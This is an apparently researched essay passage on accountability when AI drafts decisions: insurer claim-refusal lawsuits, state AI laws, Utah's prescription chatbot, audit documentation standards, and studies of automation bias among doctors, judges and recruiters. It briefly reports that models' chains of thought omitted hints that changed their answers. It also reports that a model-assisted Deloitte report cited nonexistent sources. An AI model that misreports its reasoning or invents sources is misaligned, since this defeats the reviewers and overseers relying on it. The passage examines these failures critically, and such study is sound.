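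Two lawsuits concern who, or what, makes these judgements, though neither involves a language model. One concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan, a private version of the federal insurance programme for older people. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for almost a year of care until he died. These details come from Potter (2026), *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

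His estate alleges that UnitedHealth cut off care using nH Predict, a program that predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, reports that the subsidiary running the program aimed in 2023 to keep stays within 1 per cent of the program's predictions, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. A doctor who signs refusals under such a target has little freedom to depart from those predictions.

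The complaint also alleges an error rate of 90 per cent. This is the share of appealed refusals that reviewers reversed, and only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody can infer from those 20 appeals how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Still, 90 per cent is a poor record for the refusals that reviewers examined. Across all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, patients appealed about 12 per cent of 3.2 million refusals and won more than 80 per cent of the time.

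Federal law displaced several of the estate's legal claims. Judge John Tunheim still let the estate argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract by using AI to decide insurance claims, because the company had written in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide them. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to give the families' lawyers documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors, how the company rewarded care coordinators and how its internal AI board oversaw the program. The company does not have to hand over the program's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because the court did not think these relevant to the contract claims. That division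 makes sense if the question is who decided, but it would make much less sense if the families had a right to know the real reason that the program recommended 19 days.

The latest ruling, a *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, let UnitedHealth amend its defence more than a year after the deadline. The company wanted to add the filed-rate defence, which generally stops courts from second-guessing rates that a regulator has accepted. Another insurer, Humana, faces a similar lawsuit over the same program. Under a *Scheduling Order* (2025) in that case, the two sides will file arguments until 22 December 2026 on whether it can proceed as a class action.

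### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna's system, PxDx, checks whether the procedure on a bill matches a list of diagnoses for which the company pays. According to the lawsuit against Cigna, the company's doctors used the system to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The news organisation ProPublica reported that a single doctor refused as many as 60,000 claims in a month, according to Courthouse News. Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an algorithm.

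Cigna's plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The company argued that its doctors did decide, because they used PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. The ruling is unusually direct about sign-off that is only a formality, but the judge assumed the allegations were true and has not decided whether they are. The parties were still exchanging evidence in May 2026, when their lawyers proposed an *Order to Extend Interim Discovery Deadlines* (2026).

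Three patients lost their claims about PxDx because they could not show that Cigna had used it on them. A Cigna medical officer testified that every PxDx refusal comes with its own letter, and the three had received none. They alleged that Cigna often concealed the use of PxDx, but had no evidence. Visa applicants had the same problem showing that Chinook had been used on them, although Cigna's letters at least give some patients the evidence they need to show that PxDx was used.

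### Laws on AI refusals

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, explicitly covers AI tools used by insurers. Such a tool must use the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, not rely solely on group data, and not "supplant health care provider decisionmaking". It also "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent professional may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history.

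California already had a rule that "no individual" other than a qualified professional could refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge in the Cigna case thought the patients had described a breach of that rule, though an insurer might have argued that software is not an individual.

Other states have followed with different wording. Since September 2025, Texas has barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Because Arizona's law describes what the director has to do, it is the hardest of the three to satisfy by just signing the refusal. A breach would still be difficult to prove without records of how long each review took. State laws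 also leave large gaps, because federal law generally shields Medicare Advantage plans and employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly from state regulation.

All three laws restrict refusals but let insurers approve care automatically. This distinction is sensible because patients rarely want to know why their insurer agreed to pay.

The federal government is meanwhile bringing AI review into traditional Medicare, which had required very little approval in advance. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain services that Medicare considers prone to waste, including some skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and knee operations. Any refusal must come from a qualified clinician.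 Doctors can resubmit a refused request, or skip the request and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves, adjusted for the quality of their work. So the clinician who signs a refusal works for a company that profits from it. Medicare's savings will not show whether the refusals were right, because a wrongful refusal saves as much as a justified one. Having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody challenged, would be more informative.

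### Whether accuracy can replace reasons

The best argument against requiring reasons at all comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium steadies people with bipolar disorder. They use both drugs because trials and experience show that they help. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should treat AI the same way, putting proof that a system is accurate before an explanation of how it works.

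Patients have also died because doctors relied on a plausible explanation. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, reasoning that such heartbeats often came before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers ran a large trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. A system supported by a good trial is therefore a better choice than one that only produces good explanations.

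A doctor can give a patient a trial result as a reason for a treatment. "This drug prevented relapses in people like you" is a good justification, even though it does not mention a mechanism. Trial results for a drug such as lithium also carry over fairly well from one patient to the next, because every patient takes the same substance. A language model, by contrast, recommends different things to different people. If its recommendations are right 95 per cent of the time, a patient still cannot tell whether hers is among the other 5 per cent without information about her own case.

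Judging a recommendation's accuracy also requires agreement on what counts as the right answer. Montgomery's doctor may have been correct that most women in Montgomery's position would deliver safely without surgery. Montgomery would still have chosen the caesarean, and the choice was hers. A model that always picked the treatment with the best average survival would make the same mistake with a patient who cared more about staying independent than about living longer. That patient can notice the problem only if somebody tells her what the recommendation assumes.

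Even an accurate prediction may not justify refusing cover. Suppose nH Predict correctly forecasts that patients like Lokken leave rehabilitation after 19 days. Some of those patients may have left because they had recovered, and others because their insurer stopped paying. The forecast does not show that Lokken can walk to the bathroom. The appeal reviewer and Lokken's doctor both need to know the clinical reason for stopping care, so that the doctor can respond to it.

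Even a very accurate system would leave many people needing to appeal. If only 5 per cent of the 3.2 million Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023 had been wrong, 160,000 patients would have had good grounds to challenge one. Accuracy can justify using a system, and a hospital choosing software should probably give it more weight than any explanation, but accuracy is much less help to a patient who has received a refusal.

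### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an idea close to the accuracy argument. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic renew prescriptions through an AI chatbot. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and asks about the patient's medicines and medical history. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the patient to one of the company's doctors (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

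State and federal law allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Utah waived its requirements and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The exemption for software that a clinician can check would be hard to apply because the chatbot deals directly with patients. The company considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell reporters whether it had sought FDA permission.

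Human doctors reviewed every renewal in the first phase, but in July the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. The state's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news. In March, 11 of its members asked the state to halt the programme, warning that it was dangerous to automatically renew medicines that have side effects or interact with other drugs. None of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the experiment had grown to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

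Prescription renewals are a good place to start. A doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug for a reason, so the chatbot only has to establish that the reason still holds. If it doesn't renew the prescription, the patient is sent to a doctor rather than refused, so hardly anyone needs grounds for an appeal. Without the chatbot, many people would run out of tablets while waiting for an appointment.

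The danger lies in the approvals. A woman who has taken the same blood pressure drug for six years may now have failing kidneys or be pregnant. If she does not mention it, the chatbot may renew a drug her doctor would have stopped. She will not complain, because she got what she asked for. Nor does anyone explain to her that her risks have changed and that other drugs exist, as *Montgomery* would require a British doctor to do.

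Utah could test whether this happens more often with the AI than with a busy doctor, who may also renew a prescription without looking closely. To measure accuracy, it would have to compare side effects and hospital admissions between patients whose prescriptions the AI renewed and similar patients who saw a doctor. Counting how often the AI agrees with doctors would not be enough, since doctors also renew prescriptions they should have stopped. The state should also require a record of what the chatbot asked, what the patient answered and which checks the software ran. If a renewal harms a patient after doctors stop reviewing, that record will be the only account of why she received the drug.

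## Auditing: what the file must show before anyone signs

An audit opinion is short and mostly standard in wording. In Britain the auditor states that a company's accounts give a true and fair view, and in the United States that they present its finances fairly, in all material respects. An error is material if it could affect what investors decide. The auditor gives reasonable assurance, a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

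Nobody can tell from an audit opinion whether the audit was careful, because careful and careless audits produce nearly the same wording. The reasons are in the working file, which holds the tests, documents, calculations and judgements behind the opinion. The firm's own reviewers and the regulator's inspectors can read this file, as can investigators and lawyers if the company collapses, but investors never see it. Unlike a refused visa applicant, who can at least compare the letter with what she knows about her own life, investors have to trust someone else to check the reasons.

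### A stranger must be able to follow the work

ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, requires the audit file to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team tested, what evidence it obtained, what significant matters arose, and which judgements led to its conclusions. If the team found information that conflicts with its conclusion on a significant matter, the file must show how the team dealt with it. The team can explain the file later to clarify it, but a spoken explanation cannot replace a missing record.

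The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, applies much the same test. Its standard *AS 1215* also requires the file to "clearly demonstrate that the work was in fact performed", and to show who did it, who reviewed it and when. Long before language models could fill in an audit checklist, the board explained in the background to an earlier version, *Auditing Standard No. 3*, that initialled steps in an audit programme need working papers to support them.

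In 2024 the PCAOB cut the maximum time auditors have to assemble the final file from 45 days to 14, according to an SEC notice. There is a real risk that auditors will improve the record late. In 2022 KPMG was fined £14.4 million in Britain because its staff had misled inspectors about two audits, one of them of Carillion, a construction company that later collapsed. Staff had written minutes of meetings during the inspection and presented them as records made when the meetings took place. Now that a language model can write such minutes, inspectors will probably need to check more carefully when a document was created.

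### What the partner answers for

The engagement partner leads the audit and is responsible for its quality. ISA 220, the international standard on managing an audit, requires the partner to review the file on significant matters and judgements. The partner must also have been involved enough throughout the audit to have a basis for deciding that the conclusions are right, so reading a good summary at the end would not be enough.

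Auditors must also exercise professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. ISA 220 lists automation bias among the things that can undermine it. A partner can adopt an AI draft on much the same terms as a judge, but much of what the model reads comes from the company's management, which usually wants the auditor to agree with it. That makes the draft more like an order written by the winning side's lawyer than a memo from a neutral clerk.

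Some of the auditor's reasoning becomes public. Auditors of listed companies must describe key audit matters, the issues that mattered most in the audit, and explain how they dealt with them. The American equivalent, critical audit matters, covers issues that relate to material accounts or disclosures and involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. Investors often learn from these passages that the auditor challenged a growth forecast, but less often what the auditor found, so most of the explanation still has to be in the file.

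### A conclusion about goodwill

Suppose Marlow Bakeries, an invented company, bought a maker of gluten-free bread for £40 million more than its identifiable assets were worth. Accountants call the extra £40 million goodwill. Marlow's accounts now show the bread business at £130 million, including the goodwill. Every year Marlow must check that the business is still worth at least that much, and write the goodwill down if it is not.

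Marlow expects the business to produce £10 million in cash next year, and the cash to grow at a steady rate after that. It uses a discount rate of 10 per cent to allow for risk and delay:

value = next year's cash / (discount rate − growth rate)

Real tests usually forecast the first few years separately, but the long-term growth rate often matters just as much.

| Growth rate | Value of the business | Compared with £130 million |
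|---|---|---|
| 3% | £142.9 million | £12.9 million to spare |
| 2.5% | £133.3 million | £3.3 million to spare |
| 2% | £125 million | £5 million write-down |

Management assumed growth of 3 per cent. The audit team gives management's paper to an AI tool, which drafts the conclusion that no write-down is needed because the business is worth £12.9 million more than its value in the accounts. The arithmetic is correct, but a write-down becomes necessary if growth is below about 2.3 per cent. A trade body forecasts growth of only 2 per cent in bread sales, and the business lost a supermarket customer in the autumn.

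A senior manager on the audit team asks why growth should be 3 per cent. Management has no good answer and lowers it to 2.5 per cent, the average for gluten-free bread over the past ten years. The conclusion survives, though with much less to spare, and Marlow should tell investors how small a change would force a write-down. The file needs to show how the team got there:

| Subject | What the file should record |
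|---|---|
| Growth assumption | Management's original 3 per cent, the change to 2.5 per cent, the sales data supporting it, and the 2.3 per cent point at which a write-down begins |
| Contrary evidence | The 2 per cent forecast and the £5 million write-down it implies; why the team gave it less weight, namely that it covers all bread; and a check that the £10 million excludes the lost customer |
| The tool | Its name and version, the documents and prompts it received, and how the team checked and used its output |
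| The challenge | Who questioned the 3 per cent and when, what management replied, and what changed as a result |

Another auditor might think the 2 per cent forecast deserved more weight. With this file, that auditor could see exactly where to disagree and calculate that the disagreement is worth £5 million.

Now suppose the file contained only this paragraph, which a model could write for almost any company:

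> We evaluated management's impairment model and challenged its key assumptions, including long-term growth. We considered the growth rate reasonable given historical performance and the market outlook. Sensitivity analysis showed sufficient headroom. We therefore agree that no impairment is required.

The paragraph fails the test, although it is fluent and its conclusion is defensible. A stranger could not tell from it which years of performance the team looked at, whose outlook the team used or how far growth could fall. The paragraph also omits the 2 per cent forecast. The sensitivity analysis it reports may never have happened, because a model trained on many such memos can write that somebody ran one whether or not anybody did. A reviewer who checked only the grammar and the £142.9 million would probably approve it.

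Human auditors already struggle with this part of the job. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, found problems in 49 per cent of the inspections in which it looked at the impairment of long-term assets such as goodwill (*Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*, 2026). The problems were most often in how auditors had evaluated and challenged key assumptions. Firms listed over-reliance on the previous year's work among the causes of poor audits generally. Giving an AI model last year's memo as a template could make that habit worse.

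### What British guidance asks auditors to record

The audit regulator's *AI in audit* (FRC, June 2025) sets out what firms should document about AI. Firms can keep most of the technical material, such as records of how they developed and tested a tool, centrally. For a tool that performs audit procedures, the audit file should normally contain a brief description of the tool, its version, the data or prompts the team entered, the team's reasons for using it, and an explanation of how the output affected the team's conclusions. The guidance is not prescriptive, and firms are still bound only by the auditing and quality standards.

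Two of its allowances could leave gaps in the Marlow file. The first is for tools that only support the work, including those that write first drafts of working papers. The team may not have to mention these tools if an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the opinion without knowing about them. That makes sense when a model tidies up prose, but it is harder to defend when the team first encountered the argument that 3 per cent was reasonable in the model's draft. The two uses are easy to confuse.

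The second allowance lets a team that runs a tool several times use its judgement about whether to record key aspects of every run or only the last. A team that asked four times whether Marlow needed a write-down, and got "yes" three times, would have contrary information that belongs on the file, and keeping only the fourth answer would hide it.

The FRC also accepts explanations that are approximate or produced after the fact, provided they show how a tool's inputs influence its outputs. This is sensible for software that flags unusual transactions, because the auditor then investigates each one. Such an explanation would be a weak basis for relying on a model's assessment of growth.

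The FRC, the audit regulator, reviewed the six largest firms in its *Thematic Review* (2025). Most had well-established processes for approving automated tools, but only two recorded a tool's limitations in their approval documents. Firms mostly monitored how many teams used the popular tools, typically for licensing, and one reported usage against targets. None formally measured whether the tools made audits better or worse. The firms supplied most of this information in 2024, when their generative AI was limited to aids such as chatbots, so their practice may have improved since.

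### The 2026 guidance on generative AI

The regulator followed this in March 2026 with guidance on generative AI and on agentic AI, which can take several steps towards a goal by itself. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first from any audit regulator worldwide. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) sorts a model's mistakes into fabrications, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. It also covers the risk that an auditor misuses a good output, for instance by treating a summary of the leases in a set of contracts as a summary of everything in them.

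Human review works very differently in its two worked examples. In one, a model summarises a company's board minutes, and the auditor must still read the minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate. The imagined firm considered a lighter review but was not confident that current models were consistent enough. In the other, a tool scores contracts for the risk that the company has recorded revenue wrongly. Nobody checks the scores one by one. The firm relies on having tested the tool beforehand, the tool refers doubtful points to a person, and auditors examine the highest-scoring contracts.

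The difference makes sense because auditors use the second tool only to choose where to look. Marlow's memo is more like the minutes, or worse, since it contains a judgement, not just a summary. The FRC suggests a reviewer might form an independent view to compare with the tool's output. For Marlow, the reviewer could write down a plausible growth rate before opening the draft.

The FRC suggests, less convincingly, that an output might include the chain of thought that led to it, so that auditors don't misinterpret it. In Young's experiments, models' chains of thought often left out a hint that had changed their answer. A chain of thought can help a reviewer find the sources the model cites, but it is poor evidence that nothing else influenced the conclusion.

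Auditors increasingly offer companies insights from AI, and in November the regulator issued guidance on how this could threaten their independence. Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, reports that the guidance lists self-review as one of four threats. If the audit firm's tool had helped Marlow's management choose its growth rate, the auditor would be checking the firm's own work. The guidance explains existing rules without adding new ones.

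### American and international positions

The PCAOB has mostly applied its general standards to AI. In July 2024 its staff reported on conversations with audit firms, which were then using generative AI mainly for administration and research. The firms said that the person using a tool remained responsible for the result. That year the board also changed its rules on evidence to cover software that analyses large amounts of electronic data, with effect for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. An auditor who uses such software to pick out transactions must consider whether those transactions point to misstatements or weak controls.

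The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the ISAs, has likewise relied mainly on standards that apply whatever tools an auditor uses. The board that sets accountants' international code of ethics has been more specific. Under changes that took effect in December 2024, an accountant who intends to use a technology's output must decide whether it is appropriate for the purpose, considering, among other things, whether the accountant or an available expert can understand and explain the technology. A partner could fall short on this point even if Marlow's memo turned out to be right.

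### No British case about AI-written audit work so far

None of the inspection themes or concluded cases that Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) highlighted in July 2026 was about audit work produced by AI. Clyde & Co's *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists familiar failings such as too little scepticism and evidence. Barbour (2026), in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*, points out that the March guidance was not a response to known deficiencies in audits either.

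This is weak evidence that the work is sound. Inspectors saw only limited use of generative AI on audits in the past year, although the FRC reports that some firms now use it to perform procedures and write documentation. Enforcement is also slow. Cases settled in the year to March 2026 had taken 50 months on average, according to Clyde & Co, so most of them concerned audits from before these tools were in common use. A defective file written partly with AI this year might not lead to a published decision until 2030 or later.

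The FRC plans to review how the largest firms control generative AI, and its *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026) warns that people under investigation must be ready to "identify, explain and justify their use of AI". Its investigators now routinely obtain Teams and WhatsApp messages, and it wants firms' retention policies to cover AI use as well. A partner who deleted the prompts behind the Marlow memo would struggle to justify the tool's part in it.

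### Deloitte Australia's refund

The best-known failure at a large accounting firm was in consulting. In 2025 Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the government, under a contract worth about A$440,000, on a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used a language model. The firm also agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance and the recommendations had not changed.

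The Deloitte case shows that a report can pass a large firm's review without anybody noticing that cited sources do not exist. Looking up each reference would have revealed this. The assurance about the recommendations is difficult to assess, because readers cannot easily tell how much a recommendation relied on a nonexistent source. Deloitte was not auditing accounts, so the case is not evidence of whether its audits comply with ISA 230.

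Rudge could find the errors because the report was public and he knew the field. An audit file isn't public, so if Marlow's memo cited an invented market study, the firm's reviewers or an inspector who happened to select that audit would have to catch it. The British regulator inspected only 116 audits in its latest annual cycle.

### Testing every transaction

Auditors have traditionally tested samples, but AI tools can examine every transaction a company records. Supporters argue that this gives much stronger evidence. *Why data analytics is crucial in improving audit quality* (2026), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), says more broadly that data analytics makes audits more effective and more focused on risk.

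When fraud is rare, a small random sample will probably miss it. Suppose a company records a million sales, of which 100 are fake. A random sample of 60 has about a 0.6 per cent chance of including any of them. A tool that scores all million sales has at least a chance of flagging each fake.

But suppose the tool flags 10,000 sales and catches 90 of the 100 fakes. More than 99 per cent of the flagged sales are then genuine, and no team has time to investigate them all. Raising the threshold will reduce the number of warnings, but the tool will miss more fakes. If the team instead leaves thousands of warnings unexplained, the file will record a lot of possible contrary evidence that nobody resolved.

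Scoring a sale also tests it less thoroughly than examining it. An auditor who samples a sale can look for proof of delivery and ask the customer to confirm it. A tool that compares the ledger with the invoices will find nothing wrong if a fraudster forged both. The FRC accepts that AI tests of whole populations may be less conclusive about each item, and leaves auditors to judge how persuasive the results are.

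The scores can also mislead in less obvious ways. In an invented example from the FRC, a tool flags accounting entries because their amounts are unusual for their descriptions. The team finds that the amounts are right, which means that the other entries with the same description, which the tool had treated as normal, might be the suspicious ones. The team then examines those entries and finds that they are genuine but have the wrong description. Without this second check, the file would have shown that the tool had tested every entry and the team had cleared every warning, even though the team had not examined the riskier entries.

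Whole-population testing is most useful for deciding which transactions to examine, and the file is stronger if it also shows what the team found when it examined them. A statement that software tested all million sales is weak evidence that any particular sale took place. It is still hard to establish whether these tools improve audits overall, because the largest firms were not formally measuring their effect when the regulator last reviewed them.

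## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

If an accountable person is allowed to adopt an AI draft, they have to notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with doctors and less often with judges, law students, recruiters and bankers. The relevant measure is the catch rate, the share of an AI's errors that reviewers correct or refuse to follow.

### Why people accept wrong output

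Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, first attracted attention in aviation research. It can lead a reviewer to act on false output, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which software had wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat from heart traces. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need.

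Reviewers miss errors partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment where 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. People also defer more when an output is hard to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Time pressure makes every check harder to fit in. A reviewer in a hurry can still look up a date, but has to read the whole file to find out whether a draft has given a witness's evidence too little weight.

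Another cause is anchoring, in which people stay close to the first answer they see. In simulated criminal cases, wrong advice misled participants more when they saw it before judging the defendant than when they saw it afterwards. An official who finds a finished refusal at the top of a file is in the same position as the participants who saw the advice first.

Fluent prose may add to the problem by making a weak answer look confident, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that tested this directly.

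Disagreeing with a machine can also be risky for the reviewer. The economist Alex Albright studied judges setting bail in Kentucky, who received the same risk predictions throughout but only sometimes a recommendation on how to act on them. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail by 50 per cent. Albright suggests that judges are blamed less for a mistake that follows the recommendation than for one that goes against it, because a judge who releases somebody dangerous can then point to the system's advice.

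### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that the researchers had made up but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Few hospitals would use a system that was wrong this often, so the figures are better evidence of how people respond to bad advice than of how many errors reach patients.

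A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors could see the original suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

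*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5 and 76.1 per cent of cases respectively. Both groups had sound advice in the other three cases. If they did equally well on those, the gap in first-choice diagnoses was about 29 points in the cases where the advice differed. Every participant had taken a 20-hour training course, so the trial cannot show whether training helps, but it does show that 20 hours is not enough to stop flawed advice from causing errors.

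Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how doctors respond to AI answers that cite sources. First, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, judged whether its cited sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Over 736 decisions, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

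The citations helped when CORA was right and did harm when it was wrong. Doctors who started with the correct answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is large, and it is worrying for anyone who hopes reviewers can protect themselves by checking citations, because a real source can appear to support a wrong conclusion.

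CORA was wrong in 92 of the study's 736 decisions, and the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, an overall catch rate of 34 per cent. They ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions in which CORA was right, mostly because they stuck with their own mistake. A doctor who accepted every answer from CORA would have been right 87.5 per cent of the time.

### Reviewers who knew the system was biased

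Governments often rely on human oversight to stop a flawed system from doing harm. In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that provided for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect. He also argued that such policies can make things worse, because they give agencies a justification for using systems they should not use at all.

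The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this kind of oversight in 2023. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

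The warning made no visible difference, since people followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, but those who used the generic AI favoured men.

Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice only 55 per cent of the time. Someone who ignored the advice would have agreed with it about half the time, because there were only two applicants to choose from. Most participants would have earned more by always following it. The researchers therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, or distrust of automated advice, rather than automation bias. Participants tended to override the fair AI when it conflicted with their own preferences, and to follow the generic AI when it agreed with them.

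The result is a problem for the adoption view because willingness to disagree is not enough. These reviewers rejected plenty of advice, but often advice they should have accepted. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the advice.

### When people and AI did better together

The most encouraging evidence comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. When a company sues over a debt and the defendant does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment. Court staff review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, spending about four minutes on each file, which averages about 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built with the court. The tool checks each file against seven legal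 requirements and quotes the passages it relies on.

One study randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without an AI tool. Across the seven requirements they had to assess, students with the tool were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26 per cent less time. They also did better than the tool alone on six of the seven, although the advantage was small and not statistically significant. One requirement was that the company had documented the last payment and sued within four years of it. Unaided students judged this correctly 78 per cent of the time, the tool 87 per cent, and students with the tool 88 per cent. Students with the tool caught most of its errors, but sometimes accepted one that unaided students avoided.

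This task suited human review unusually well. Most of the questions had a definite answer in the file, and checking the tool's quotation was quicker than finding the passage. CORA's citations were harder to use because a doctor had to decide whether a general source settled a particular patient's case. A draft's prediction about whether a visa applicant will go home is harder still to check, since no passage in the file can settle it. The students also had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, so court staff with four minutes might catch fewer errors.

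The largest experiment with working judges took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly gave some of 1,559 trial judges access to the assistant JudgeGPT, and some of those given access also received training in how to use it. They estimate that access with training led to 1,848 more resolved cases a year in a district with typical exposure, an increase of 6.3 per cent. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing improved slightly.

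These are good results, and the stable appeal rate is evidence against a large increase in bad judgments. But it is only indirect evidence of how well judges catch errors, because people appeal only if they notice a mistake and can afford to challenge it. The training may have helped by keeping judges away from the riskiest uses. Trained judges used the tool more to improve and summarise text, and less for open-ended legal questions whose answers are hard to check.

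In medicine, a doctor with AI often does no better than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial of 50 doctors in which those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports another trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but the doctors still did not clearly beat the AI.

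*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which reports a trial of an AI system for reading lung tissue samples, offers similarly mixed evidence. With the system's help, pathologists corrected their own earlier mistake in 9.1 per cent of 5,264 readings. The system was wrong in only 2.3 per cent, so the trial is much better evidence that AI can catch pathologists' errors than that pathologists can catch the AI's.

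If accuracy were all that mattered, some of these results would be a reason to remove the reviewer. Supporters of the adoption view cannot accept this, because nobody would then have considered the reasons or be answerable for them. But they have to admit that a reviewer may sometimes make decisions less accurate.

### Employers who thought that people were deciding

Organisations can be mistaken about whether they have a human reviewer. In 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reported on employers that used automated tools to score job applicants. Most of them believed the tools only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

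The ICO gives the example of a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although a person clicked on every rejection, the ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as automated because nobody considered whether the score was right.

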